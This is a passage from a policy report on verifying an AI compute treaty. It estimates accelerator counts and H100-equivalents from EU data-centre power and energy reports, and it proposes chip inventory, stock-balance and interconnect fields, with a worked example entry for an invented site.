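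A government could still make its register much more convincing without finding every small site. For each grid connection or generating plant above 10 MW, it could record whether the user is a registered data centre, an exempt defence site or something else, and let inspectors check a random sample of entries. It would have to say that it can't vouch for the register's completeness below 10 MW.

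## Estimating computing capacity from reported power

An energy registry holds kilowatts, but a compute declaration needs chips. The conversion takes two steps:

accelerators = installed IT power × share of that power going to AI servers ÷ server power per accelerator

H100-equivalents = accelerators × speed relative to an H100

A registry supplies only the first of these inputs. Manufacturers publish server power and speed, but a verifier has to know the chip model to look them up. Operators don't report the AI share. The estimate is therefore usually an upper limit on the computing capacity a site could contain, and is often well above the actual capacity.

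### Where the inputs come from

Installed IT power is the sum of the machines' nominal power, but the European Commission's regulation doesn't specify which of a machine's several ratings counts as nominal. NVIDIA gives its DGX H100 server, which contains eight H100s, a maximum draw of 10.2 kW. Its six 3.3 kW power supplies, two of them spares, add up to 19.8 kW. An operator who adds up the power supply ratings reports nearly twice as much as one who uses the maximum draw. A verifier who doesn't know which figure the operator used could misestimate computing capacity by the same factor.

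The AI share of IT power is below 100% even at a site that runs only AI, because the switches between servers and the machines that manage the cluster also use power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the capacity of large AI sites, sets total IT power at 1.14 times the power of the AI servers. The servers' share is therefore 1 ÷ 1.14, or 88%.

Server power per accelerator includes the processors, memory and fans in the same box. For the DGX H100 it is 10.2 ÷ 8 = 1.275 kW, though the H100 itself draws only 0.7 kW. Newer systems fill a whole rack. Lenovo rates its version of the GB300 NVL72, which has 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation chips, at 135 kW, or about 1.9 kW per chip, with peaks of up to 155 kW. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is NVIDIA's current rack-scale system and is in full production. It also has 72 chips and has a maximum rating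 of 227 kW, or 3.15 kW per chip. These are thermal design figures for planning power and cooling, and NVIDIA warns that they don't predict what a real workload will draw.

When a manufacturer publishes the power of a chip but not of its server, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network. That factor comes from a Blackwell rack and fits older machines less well. For the H100, it gives 1.22 kW per chip instead of 1.45 kW, which makes the estimated number of chips about 19% too high.

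A chip's speed relative to an H100 can depend on the precision of the numbers it multiplies. Epoch AI uses 8-bit floating-point numbers because it believes that most frontier training runs use them. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at 8 bits and half as many at 16 bits, the precision used in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. NVIDIA lists 720 × 10^15 operations a second for the GB300 rack at 8 bits and 360 × 10^15 at 16 bits. Both of NVIDIA's figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the multiplications and that most work can't use, so a verifier has to halve them. Each chip in the rack is then about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at either precision.

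The choice of number format matters a lot for the Rubin chip. NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet lists preliminary floating-point speeds of 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 8 bits and 4 × 10^15 at 16 bits. One Rubin therefore counts as 8.8 H100s under Epoch AI's definition and 4.0 under the draft treaty's. Its speed with 8-bit integers is only 0.25 × 10^15, a seventieth of its 8-bit floating-point speed and far below the H100's. If a treaty specified only "8-bit operations", a state could use the integer figure and declare the Rubin as slower than the 2022 H100.

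### A 500 kW site

Suppose a site has exactly 500 kW of installed IT power, the threshold for the European database, and fills it with H100 servers. Dividing 500 by 1.275 gives 392 chips. That leaves nothing for the network, so a more realistic figure is 500 × 0.88 ÷ 1.275, or 344. The same calculation for the newer racks gives:

| System | Server power per chip | Chips in 500 kW | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
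|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 1.275 kW | 344 | 344 | 344 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1.875 kW | 234 | 591 | 591 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3.15 kW | 139 | 1,230 | 563 |

The number of chips falls by more than half from the H100 to the Rubin, while 8-bit capacity rises 3.6-fold. Chips are installed in whole racks, so a real site would have 72 Rubin chips, or 144 with a smaller network. The Rubin delivers slightly less 16-bit capacity per kilowatt than the GB300. Nearly all of the latest gain in efficiency is at low precision, so a treaty that measures capacity in 16-bit operations would not capture it.

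Two manufacturers' designs show that these figures are about right. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows 1.2 MW for eight GB200 racks with their network, or 2.1 kW per chip, which matches the GB300 figure with Epoch AI's network allowance. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* puts 1,152 Rubin chips in a 5 MW power envelope, or 4.3 kW per chip. The 16 racks account for 3.6 MW of that, and adding 14% for the network and then 20% for cooling and other overheads brings the total to about 5 MW. A verifier could easily mistake the 5 MW for server power, divide it by 3.15 kW per chip, and expect 1,586 chips, which is 38% too many.

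A common rule of thumb is 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The true figure is 1.45 kW for H100s, including the network, and 0.41 kW for Rubin chips at 8 bits. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips needed over 10 GW, or roughly 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent. The rule still works for a mixed national stock, but it could understate capacity at a new site by more than half.

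Power management can further increase the number of chips at a site. NVIDIA sells a framework that moves unused power between racks and, together with more efficient cooling, fits up to 40% more chips into the same site power. The possible gain is smaller for training than for inference. Under the European definition, the extra chips should still count, because the operator adds up the machines' nominal power even if they never all reach it at the same time. But an operator who instead reports the building's rated load would give the same number with or without the extra chips.

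A site that reports 500 kW and is known to be full of NVIDIA's AI servers could therefore have anywhere from about 180 to 1,700 H100-equivalents. The low figure applies if the chips are H100s and the operator added up the power supply labels, and the high figure applies if they are Rubin chips under power management. Knowing the chip model removes most of this uncertainty, and a precise definition of nominal power removes much of the rest.

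### The average German site

Data-centre reports also include energy figures, which give a different estimate from installed power. According to the European Commission's study, the average German site in the first reporting round had 2,931 kW of installed IT power. Over the year, its computing equipment used 10,485,466 kWh and the whole site used 14,084,560 kWh. This gives a PUE of 1.34 and an average IT load of 1,197 kW, or 41% of the installed power.

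If H100 servers filled this site, the installed power would imply about 2,020 chips. The same formula applied to the average load of 1,197 kW gives only 820, which is too low because the machines weren't running at full power all year. To estimate chips from energy use, a verifier also needs to know the average draw as a share of capacity. Epoch AI puts this at 60–80% for large AI data centres. On that assumption, the average load implies between 1,500 and 2,000 kW of equipment, or 1,030 to 1,370 H100s.

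That is still well short of 2,020, probably because most of these machines aren't AI servers. Ordinary business servers are idle much of the time, and some operators will have reported the rated load of a half-empty building. A site that averages 70% of its installed power is therefore a better candidate for a letter asking about accelerators than one that averages 40%, although a busy web host could also reach 70%.

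The 41% may be inaccurate because some operators left the power field blank, so the averages may cover different groups of sites. Dividing Germany's reported totals by these averages suggests about 323 sites behind the power figure and 327 behind the energy figures, so the effect is probably small unless the missing sites were very large. The EU-wide averages have a serious problem, because wrong entries inflate average installed power so much that the average IT load would be only 10% of it. The EU medians are more believable. They are 1,287 kW of installed power and 5,378,639 kWh of IT energy, which imply an average IT load of 48% of installed power. But the two medians may come from different sites, so a verifier should calculate the ratio for each site before averaging.

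The unknown AI share matters far more than any of this. The table shows how many H100-equivalents, at 8-bit precision, a site with 2,931 kW could have for different AI shares and chips.

| Share of IT power going to AI servers | H100 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 230 | 390 | 820 |
| 50% | 1,150 | 1,970 | 4,110 |
| 88% (AI only) | 2,020 | 3,460 | 7,210 |

The German figures are for 2023, before either of the newer racks existed, so about 2,020 is a reasonable ceiling for that year. A site reporting the same power for 2026 could have anywhere from none to 7,210, or more if it uses power management.

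Knowing who owns a site and when it opened can narrow the estimate. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. For a Google site that started up in early 2026, it assumes two generations of TPU, Google's own accelerator, and for a Microsoft site operating by mid-2025, it assumes NVIDIA's B200. A government with a registry has the operator's name and the opening date, so it could do the same for companies that run their own machines. The method doesn't work as well for colocation sites, where the registry names the landlord rather than the tenants who own the machines, or for old buildings, where the machines may have been replaced since opening.

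### Energy as a check on a declaration

Energy data are more useful for checking a declared chip count than for estimating one. The check compares the reported IT energy with the maximum the declared chips could have used.

Suppose a state declares 5,000 H100s at a site. Together with their network, they draw at most 7.3 MW, or about 64 GWh over a year. If the operator reported 150 GWh of IT energy for the year, other equipment must have used at least 86 GWh, an average of 9.9 MW. That equipment could be ordinary servers, but it could also be another 6,800 H100s at full power, or 9,700 at 70%. At a mixed commercial site, the discrepancy justifies asking what the other equipment is. If the operator has told the government that the site is used only for AI, the discrepancy is much harder to explain, and inspectors should count the chips on site.

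A state can also declare more chips than its electricity use would suggest. If the state had declared 20,000 H100s at a site that used 64 GWh, the chips would have averaged a quarter of full power. They may have arrived in October or stood idle for lack of customers. But chips listed at this site may also be in a building that the state hasn't declared. Verifiers tend to look for chips missing from a declaration, so they could easily accept one that lists too many.

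A verifier who has only a site's total energy must assume a PUE. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. These are meant as ratios at peak load, which are slightly higher than yearly averages because cooling uses the most power on hot days. For the average German site, which draws 1,608 kW in total, the two values give IT loads of 1,340 and 1,149 kW. Both are within 12% of the metered 1,197 kW, an error much smaller than the uncertainty about the AI share.

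All of these tests depend on figures that the operator or a supplier provides. Satellite images of the cooling equipment offer an outside check, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site reports 10 MW and the estimate from images is 13 MW, the difference is within that margin. If the estimate is 30 MW, at least one of the figures is wrong, and it may be the estimate. When Epoch AI mistook the type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

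### From treaty thresholds back to power

Running the formula backwards gives the power at which a site could exceed a treaty's threshold. The limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is sixteen H100s, which fill two DGX servers and need about 20 kW. The draft defines this limit as 15,824 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Four Rubin chips exceed it, reaching 16,000 trillion with about 13 kW. A site with one full Vera Rubin rack would have about 18 times the limit but report only 227 kW, and it might not have to report at all.

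The revoked US executive order set a threshold at the other extreme, 10^20 operations a second, without specifying the numerical precision. The table gives the installed IT power at which a site reaches each level. The figures include the network allowance except in the first row, where the clusters are small enough to need hardly any switches.

| Threshold | H100 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
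| 16 H100-equivalents, 16-bit | 20 kW | 13 kW | 13 kW |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents, 8-bit | 1.5 MW | 850 kW | 410 kW |
| 10^20 operations a second, 16-bit | 147 MW | 86 MW | 90 MW |
| 10^20 operations a second, 8-bit | 73 MW | 43 MW | 21 MW |

In the last row, the same threshold corresponds to 73 MW or 21 MW depending on the chip, and with H100s the choice of precision can double the power. Screening for sites above 100 MW would now miss most of the sites that qualify, though it would have been reasonable when the servers for 10^20 operations a second needed that much power.

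The unit a treaty uses for its threshold also affects how easily power data reveals a cluster. If the threshold is a number of chips, newer generations make a cluster easier to find because each chip draws more power. For example, 5,000 H100s need 7.3 MW, while 5,000 Rubin chips need 18 MW. With a threshold in H100-equivalents, newer generations make a cluster harder to find, because a cluster at the threshold draws less power. A treaty body that wants to screen with power data therefore has a small reason to prefer a chip count, although H100-equivalents better measure what a cluster can do.

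### What power data can and can't settle

A verifier can use installed power to set an upper limit on the accelerators at a site, and so rule sites out. A 600 kW hospital data centre can't run 10,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it uses. The limit holds only if the verifier assumes the most efficient chip on sale and allows for power management and growth during the year.

Power data can also help inspectors decide roughly which sites to inspect first. The order isn't always right. For example, a 3 MW site full of Rubin chips has about 7,400 H100-equivalents, more than the 6,900 at a 10 MW site full of H100s. Adding the date of the newest equipment would fix most such cases, but the only date on the European form is when the site opened.

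Reported power sets no matching lower limit on accelerators, because any amount of it could be going to ordinary servers. The figures also don't identify the chip model, since 1 MW of H100s and 1 MW of Rubin chips give the same meter reading. Nor do they show whether several sites form a single cluster. Ten 450 kW halls in different towns could together hold about 11,000 H100-equivalents without any report to the European database. If one company owned and linked all ten, they would count as one cluster under several of the treaty proposals.

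### Is 500 kW low enough?

The European threshold of 500 kW is far below the power of the largest AI sites. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database average 157 MW of IT power (15.1 GW in total), more than 300 times the threshold, and the biggest exceed 1,000 MW. Computing capacity is also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered worldwide.

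The European reporting threshold is therefore much lower than a treaty aimed at the largest projects needs. Even under the assumptions that make a cluster hardest to detect, a site needs about 21 MW to reach 10^20 operations a second, which is about 40 times the threshold. Such a treaty could use a threshold of 10 MW and avoid having to write to hundreds of operators. Sites missing from the registry would be a bigger problem than the threshold.

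A treaty that covers clusters of a few thousand accelerators can also use a 500 kW threshold, if each cluster is in one place. Two thousand H100s need 2.9 MW, and two thousand Rubin chips need 7.2 MW. These are medium-sized data centres that outsiders may not know about. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and says that the many sites below 100 MW could together be significant. A registry with a 500 kW threshold is most valuable for these smaller sites, because it could list thousands that nobody will find from the air.

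The 500 kW reporting threshold no longer covers every site with around 1,000 H100-equivalents. It did when the H100 was the best chip available, but a site with Rubin chips can have 1,230 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision before it reaches 500 kW, and perhaps 1,700 with power management. The threshold would have to fall to about 140 kW to cover every site with the capacity that 500 kW of H100s provided. Germany's lower threshold, equivalent to about 230 kW of computing equipment, would still cover a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which is an argument for keeping it.

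A reporting threshold of 500 kW is far too high for a strict ban on training. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a site just below the threshold could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in nine or ten days if it were full of Rubin chips, or in 34 days with H100s. A run of 10^26 operations would take the Rubin site more than two and a half years, so frontier-scale training isn't the concern. A threshold low enough for a strict ban would be about 13 kW, which would cover the server rooms of schools, law firms and small factories, nearly all of which have no accelerators. A government looking for clusters that small would do better to start from chip sales records.

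## Adding chip inventories and interconnects to the form

The server capacity indicator (CSERV) is the closest thing to a chip field on the European form. It omits accelerators however carefully operators report it, because the benchmark behind it tests a server's central processor (CPU), memory and storage. A simple count of chips would be less work for operators and far more useful to a treaty body. The form would also need a few lines on the interconnect, which no version has included.

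### How operators calculate the indicator

Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, operators add up their servers' performance scores from SERT, a benchmark program for general-purpose servers. An operator can take a score from the manufacturer, look it up in a table of CPU part numbers or estimate it from a similar machine. The Green Grid, an industry group that develops data centre metrics, proposed one standard score in *TGG's Position on the Metric to Calculate ICT Server Capacity (Cserv)* (2024). It then published a calculation method for standard CPUs, *IT Work Capacity v1 Metric*.

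This score uses only the CPU part of SERT. A tester runs seven tasks at full load, including compressing, encrypting and sorting data. The score is the geometric mean of the seven results (the seventh root of their product). The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions to Commission Regulation (EU) No 2019/424* (2020) gives the example of a typical two-CPU server with results from 2.9 to 6.7 and a score of 4.35. A data centre with 1,000 such servers would report 4,350.

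The European Commission introduced the score in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424* (2019), known as the Ecodesign regulation for servers, to help set limits on how much power a server may draw while idle. A server with a faster CPU is allowed more power, and one with two CPUs gets 7 watts per point, or about 30 watts in the example. This is a sensible use of a CPU score. The idea of adding up the scores to describe a whole data centre came later.

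The Ecodesign regulation covers servers with up to four CPU sockets. It excludes larger machines, network servers, server appliances (sealed machines that do one job) and a few other types. Manufacturers don't have to publish scores for excluded products, so a data centre that uses them has to estimate the scores. The regulation does cover servers with built-in accelerators and servers designed for high-performance computing or deep learning. It exempts them from the efficiency minimums, but their manufacturers must still publish a performance figure.

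That figure barely reflects the server's accelerators. The regulation defines a server's processor as its CPU, and testers must remove any accelerators on add-in cards before they measure performance. Accelerators built into the server stay in place but add nothing to the score, because the seven tasks run on the CPU. A server with eight H100s can therefore score 4.35, the same as an otherwise identical server with none.

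A site with 1,000 ordinary servers of 1 kW each and a site with 100 H100 servers of 10.2 kW each both have about 1 MW of equipment. If all the servers have similar CPUs, the first site reports an indicator of 4,350 and the second reports 435, although the second has 800 H100s. An official could use this to look for accelerators, since a site with high power and a low indicator may well be full of them. But such a site may instead be full of storage equipment, or its operator may have filled in the form wrongly.

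Wrong entries are common enough to make the test unreliable. The Uptime Institute found that several operators had entered the SERT efficiency score, which is performance relative to power, instead of performance. The minimum efficiency for a server with two CPUs is 9.5, so an operator who made this mistake for 1,000 such servers would report at least 9,500 when the correct total might be 4,350. Other operators planned to use a different benchmark. The European Commission warned that some SERT datasets may show CPU performance multiplied by 1,000.

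### Why GPU servers need a separate total

Accelerator makers quote speed in teraflops, or trillions of operations a second. An eight-chip H100 server reaches about 7,900 teraflops at 16-bit precision, and its CPUs might score 4.35. Adding the two gives roughly 7,904. If the accelerator speed is given in petaflops (thousands of teraflops), the sum is 7.9 plus 4.35, or about 12. The CPUs contribute almost nothing to the first total and about a third of the second, only because the unit changed. Neither total is meaningful, because sorting data and multiplying numbers have no common unit.

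In its March 2025 briefing, the Uptime Institute therefore asked the Commission to record the performance of GPU servers separately, in teraflops, and never add it to the CPU figure. Operators would also state which metric they had used. Colocation operators could enter several figures, because their tenants might use different metrics. Uptime Intelligence (2025), the institute's research arm, published a fuller method for AI servers in May.

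The institute represents its members, many of which run data centres in Europe and would have to fill in the form. It wanted a figure that is simple to report and useful for measuring work done per unit of energy, and didn't consider what an inspector would need. Still, if the Commission had agreed, Europe would now have something like China's national computing total, broken down by site. As with China's total, the numerical precision would be unclear, because the March briefing doesn't specify whether to count 8-bit or 16-bit operations.

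The European Commission has not taken up the proposal. Its March 2026 draft annexes left the server capacity indicator unchanged, with no GPU field. Uptime Intelligence responded in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the scheme failed to address the efficiency of computing equipment. Linklaters lists no change on this point in the July draft, so the adopted act very probably has no GPU field either.

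The review due by the end of 2028 might add a measure of computing performance to the form. The European Commission's March draft describes the possible new indicators as measures of how efficiently computing equipment uses energy. Calculating that efficiency requires a figure for the work done, which for AI servers could be in teraflops. But a change agreed in 2029 would probably not produce data before 2030.

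Much of the industry wants to move slowly on new IT metrics. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *A Rating Scheme for Data Centres* (2025), from a group of operators with voluntary environmental targets, says that IT metrics are not yet standardised and would use CSERV as a trial metric in the meantime. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wants no new IT metric on the public label before 2030, when it expects standards to exist. Even a standard can leave out the servers used for AI. BSI's *IT Equipment Utilization for servers (ITEUsv)*, which measures how busy servers are, excludes those that do most of their computing on accelerators.

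None of this weakens the case for an inventory, because companies can count GPUs without a standard, even if they disagree for years about how to compare a GPU's performance with a CPU's.

### Four levels of detail

A chip field could hold a total in operations per second, a total in H100-equivalents, a count of each chip model, or a list of serial numbers.

| Level of detail | Work for the operator | What a verifier can check | How it ages |
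|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | Count chips by model, then multiply by their rated speeds | Whether the site exceeds a threshold in the same unit | Badly, because the usual precision changes |
| H100-equivalents | Count chips by model, then apply an official table | The same, with easier comparison between sites | Each new chip needs a conversion factor; a new precision changes old totals |
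| Count by model | Copy from equipment records | Chips in the racks, power, sales by model, and totals in any unit | Old entries stay correct; the list of models grows |
| Serial numbers | Export from management software, scan stored chips and log every replacement | Individual chips, across sites and years | The numbers stay valid, but the list changes constantly |

Reporting either of the two totals is more work for an operator than reporting its chips by model, because it has to count them by model first and then do some extra arithmetic. The total also leaves out the count by model, which is the most useful part of the answer. For instance, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision could have 10,000 H100s or about 1,130 Rubin chips, so an inspector who has only the total doesn't know what to look for.

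Totals also go out of date. If a treaty body switched its conversion table from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, the declared capacity of a state with mostly Rubin chips would more than double, even if the state had installed nothing new. If returns list chip counts by model, the treaty body can recalculate every old return from those counts.

The treaty's list of accelerators should use manufacturers' part numbers instead of marketing names, because "H100" refers to both a 700-watt module and a slower 350-watt card. The form should define one accelerator as one package. Each of NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators has two pieces of silicon in one package, so an operator could otherwise report a rack of 72 accelerators as containing 144. The form also needs a line for models that aren't on the list yet, where the operator enters the maker, part number and quantity, because the newest chips would otherwise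 be the easiest to leave out.

Management software can usually read serial numbers from every running chip, so compiling the list should take little work. The main burden is keeping it current. If a site with 9,000 accelerators replaced 5% of them a year, it would have to record 450 changes, more than one a day.

The list allows a strong test by sampling. Suppose 5% of the listed chips are somewhere else. If an inspector asks to see the chips with 60 randomly chosen serial numbers, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The inspector should also pick 60 chips in the hall and look them up on the list, since the first test can't reveal undeclared chips.

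The best choice for a yearly form is a count of chips by model, with the list of serial numbers kept at the site for inspectors. The form could also include the list's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits even one character. The treaty body would hold the code but not the list. At a visit, inspectors would recalculate the code from the site's list and compare it with the declared one, which would reveal whether the operator had changed the list.

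Operators will object that a chip count reveals too much. DIGITALEUROPE already argues that total energy figures are sensitive because competitors could deduce a site's computing capacity and customers from them. A chip count by model would disclose that capacity more directly. This objection is strong against publishing chip counts on a public label, but weaker against confidential reporting, which the association accepts for energy.

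If governments can't agree even on confidential chip counts, they could ask operators to report installed IT power separately for servers with accelerators and for all other equipment. Operators already add up their machines' nominal power, so this would take little extra work. It would remove the largest uncertainty in estimating the number of chips from power, but it wouldn't show which chips they are. The ManagEnergy timetable allows time for a trial, since the study supporting the planned minimum standards runs until early 2028.

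### Chips that aren't in a running server

The count needs a fixed date, and it could use 31 December, as the European form's capacity fields do. On that day, every accelerator should be in exactly one state's declaration and under one of these headings:

- *Installed* chips are in a server, whether or not it is switched on.
- *Stored* chips are spares or new stock outside a server, and whoever holds the building declares them.
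- *In transit* chips stay in the sender's entry, with the destination, until the recipient signs for them.
- *Awaiting replacement* covers broken chips, which stay on the count until they reach the repairer or until someone certifies their destruction.

Energy reporting does not count chips in storage. Installed IT power demand includes only equipment in the computer rooms, so 5,000 boxed accelerators in a warehouse add nothing to it. A warehouse with no computers has no entry in the European database. The treaty form therefore needs a separate type of entry for warehouses, server assemblers and repair centres, with chip fields but no energy fields.

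When one treaty member ships chips to another, the exporting state should keep them on its count until delivery. If the exporter is outside the treaty, the importing state should count them from the moment they cross its border, because no other treaty member will be counting them.

An operator could use reported replacements to hide a cluster. If the site with 9,000 accelerators wrote off 450 a year without proof of destruction, it could set aside 1,350 in three years. That is more than 80 times the threshold of 16 H100s in the draft by Scher and colleagues, even if each chip were no faster than an H100.

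Four numbers for each model are enough to catch this:

chips at the start of the year + received − sent away or destroyed = chips at the end of the year

Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium, but they must allow for measurement error and material stuck in pipes. Chips are separate objects, so the two sides should match exactly. A difference of even one means somebody has miscounted or a chip has gone missing.

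### What sales and export records can confirm

Sales records provide a check on the "received" line. A manufacturer knows how many of each model it sold and to whom, a server assembler knows where it sent the finished machines, and an export licence names the intended user. If suppliers delivered 3,000 accelerators to a company last year and its sites declared receiving 2,400, the company has to explain the difference of 600.

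The comparison works much better by model. Suppose a country's suppliers record 10,000 H100s and 4,000 GB300 chips, while its sites declare 15,000 H100s and 2,000 GB300 chips. Both totals are about 20,000 H100-equivalents, so a verifier who saw only the totals would find no discrepancy. By model, 5,000 H100s have no known supplier and 2,000 GB300 chips are unaccounted for. The extra H100s could have been imported second-hand or smuggled.

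Serial numbers could let a verifier follow a particular chip from the factory to its current building. Warranty claims would also help, because they show who had the chip when it broke. But an export record shows only where a chip was headed on a certain date. The first buyer may have resold it since, and an export licence doesn't show whether the chip was ever shipped.

Accelerators that a company designs for its own use are harder to verify. Google can install a TPU in its own data centre without a sale, so there may be no invoice between the chip's production and its use. A verifier would have to get production figures from the factory that made the chip, which is often in another country. The treaty therefore needs a production record for these chips as well.

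### Why the traffic fields missed the interconnect

The traffic fields that the Commission is now removing cover only data entering or leaving the computer room. The links between accelerators are normally inside the room, so the form has never covered them.

A training cluster of 10,000 accelerators might give each one a network link of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, for a total of one million gigabytes per second. The building could operate with an outside connection of 12.5 gigabytes per second, enough to bring in training data and send out finished models. A video streaming site might have an outside connection of 1,000 gigabytes per second and no accelerators. Because the form counts outside connections, it would show the streaming site with 80 times the bandwidth of the training cluster.

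Even the figure for outside traffic was doubtful. The Uptime Institute reported that operators were unsure where to measure it, and that colocation operators didn't manage their tenants' traffic and had no easy way to collect the data. The wording also refers to "the data centre computer room", as though every site had only one. If a cluster filled two rooms, one operator might count the traffic between them as outside traffic and another might not.

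### Links in a rack, in a building and between sites

**Inside a rack**, short copper cables and specialised switches connect the accelerators fast enough for them to split a single matrix multiplication. Each chip in a GB300 rack can send about 7,200 gigabits per second to the other 71 combined. NVIDIA advertises this as 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. The form has to specify one direction and one unit. Otherwise, operators reporting honestly could give figures that differ by a factor of two, or of eight if someone confuses bits with bytes.

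Optical cables and larger switches connect the racks across a building, typically at 800 gigabits per second for each GB300 chip, a ninth of the speed inside the rack. This is fast enough for groups of chips to combine their corrections to the model after each training step, so the speed of these connections largely determines how many chips can train one model efficiently.

**Between sites**, all the accelerators share a few long fibres. The 2 terabytes of corrections for a trillion-parameter model take about 11 minutes to send at 25 Gbit/s, the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only 10 seconds at 1,600 Gbit/s. Distance matters less than bandwidth, because a signal travels 1,000 km through fibre in about 5 milliseconds, while the transfer takes seconds or minutes. Low bandwidth between sites is reassuring but doesn't rule out joint training, since developers can combine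 corrections less often.

The European Commission's Ecodesign regulation already defines a high-performance computing server as one made of several computers, clustered to increase their power and joined by high-speed connections. Manufacturers have to publish whether a product is in this category, so an operator could check the manual and tick a box on the form. But the regulation gives no figure for "high-speed", and the category applies to products as sold. An operator can buy 500 separate servers with eight accelerators each and connect them into a cluster of 4,000 accelerators without owning any product in the category.

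The treaty form should therefore have its own fields:

| Field | Work for the operator | What a verifier can check | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per accelerator, in one direction | Copy from data sheets and the network plan | Network ports and cables at a sample of racks | The figure stays valid, though a fixed threshold would need raising |
| Largest number of accelerators joined | Read from the network plan | Cables between rows and halls; purchases of switches | Less telling if training over slow links improves |
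| Links to other sites | List from fibre contracts | Records of the fibre's owner; equipment at both ends | More important if training over slow links improves |

The form should record each bandwidth figure with the number of chips it applies to, because a network can be faster in some parts than in others. For example, a site might have four halls with 2,000 accelerators each. Each chip has 800 Gbit/s within its hall, but the cables between halls allow only 100 Gbit/s per chip when all the chips are sending. The operator could truthfully describe this as a cluster of 2,000 or of 8,000. Entering both (2,000 at 800 Gbit/s and 8,000 at 100 Gbit/s) lets the treaty body apply its own definition of a cluster.

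Operators should declare the full capacity of their cables, regardless of current network settings. An administrator can use software to divide a cluster into isolated parts and rejoin them in minutes, while pulling new cable through a building takes weeks and leaves traces. Operators should also declare the full capacity of long-distance fibre, including unused fibres, because a company can multiply the capacity of an existing fibre by changing the equipment at each end.

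Purchase records can also help check a site's claim that its racks aren't connected to each other. Connecting 6,912 accelerators at full speed in a standard two-layer network takes three switch ports per accelerator, or 20,736 ports, which means 144 switches with 144 ports each. Records showing that the site bought these switches would be evidence against the claim.

### A completed entry

The entry below is for an invented site, Lakeside 1, with 20 MW of computing equipment at the end of 2026. Its operator owns all the machines and rents them out. On 1 October the operator switched on 48 new GB300 racks, doubling the number on site to 96. The site also has 200 eight-chip H100 servers, 3,000 ordinary servers and some storage.

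| Existing field | Entry | New field | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Municipality code | Location of the building | 1 Harbour Road |
| Month of opening | March 2025 | Date of the count | 31 December 2026 |
| Installed IT power demand, yearly average | 14,460 kW | Installed IT power on the date of the count | 20,000 kW |
| IT energy | 88.7 GWh | Power of servers with accelerators | 15,000 kW |
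| Total energy | 106.4 GWh | GB300 chips: installed / stored / awaiting replacement | 6,912 / 96 / 24 |
| Server capacity indicator | 21,437 | H100 chips: installed / stored / awaiting replacement | 1,600 / 16 / 8 |
| Computer room floor area | 4,000 m² | GB300 chips: at start of year / received / sent away | 3,504 / 3,600 / 72 |
| – | – | H100 chips: at start of year / received / sent away | 1,640 / 24 / 40 |
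| – | – | GB300 interconnect | 72 at 7,200 Gbit/s; 6,912 at 800 Gbit/s |
| – | – | H100 interconnect | 8 at 3,600 Gbit/s; 1,600 at 400 Gbit/s |
| Outgoing bandwidth (field being removed) | 250 GB/s | Links to other sites | 1,600 Gbit/s to Lakeside 2, 60 km away |
| – | – | Planned additions | 288 GB300 chips in January 2027 |

The treaty body can calculate from the counts that the installed chips equal about 19,100 H100-equivalents, or 19,400 including stored and broken chips. That is well above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data centre and, at 16-bit precision, about a fifth of the threshold in the revoked US order.

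The AI servers account for 15 MW, and a 14% allowance for their network brings that to 17.1 MW. This exceeds the 14.46 MW in the existing power field because that field is a yearly average, which counts the racks added in October at only a quarter of their power. The new year-end figure covers the same equipment and leaves 2.9 MW for ordinary servers and storage. Without that extra field, the fastest-growing sites would keep setting off false alarms.

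The server capacity indicator is misleading, as expected. For simplicity, the entry uses an assumed score of 4.35 for every machine with two CPUs, including the 18 in each GB300 rack. On that assumption, the ordinary servers account for 61% of the indicator but only 12% of the installed power.

The chip counts balance for both models. For the GB300, 3,504 + 3,600 − 72 = 7,032, which equals the sum of the 6,912 installed, 96 stored and 24 broken chips. For the H100, 1,640 + 24 − 40 = 1,624, which also matches. But the supplier's records show 3,888 GB300 chips shipped to Lakeside 1 during the year, 288 more than the site received. The difference is four racks that left the supplier on 28 December and arrived on 6 January. They should be in the supplier's entry under "in transit", and they match the planned additions at Lakeside 1. If the supplier's entry doesn't list them, inspectors can ask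 about a specific shipping date, chip model and quantity.

A verifier should next look at the link to Lakeside 2. The old bandwidth field shows 250 gigabytes per second (2,000 Gbit/s), which could all be customer traffic. According to the new field, four-fifths of it goes to Lakeside 2. At that speed, the two sites could plausibly train a model together. The verifier should check that the entry for Lakeside 2 lists the same link, then add up the accelerators at both sites before deciding which threshold applies.

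## Identifying who runs the chips
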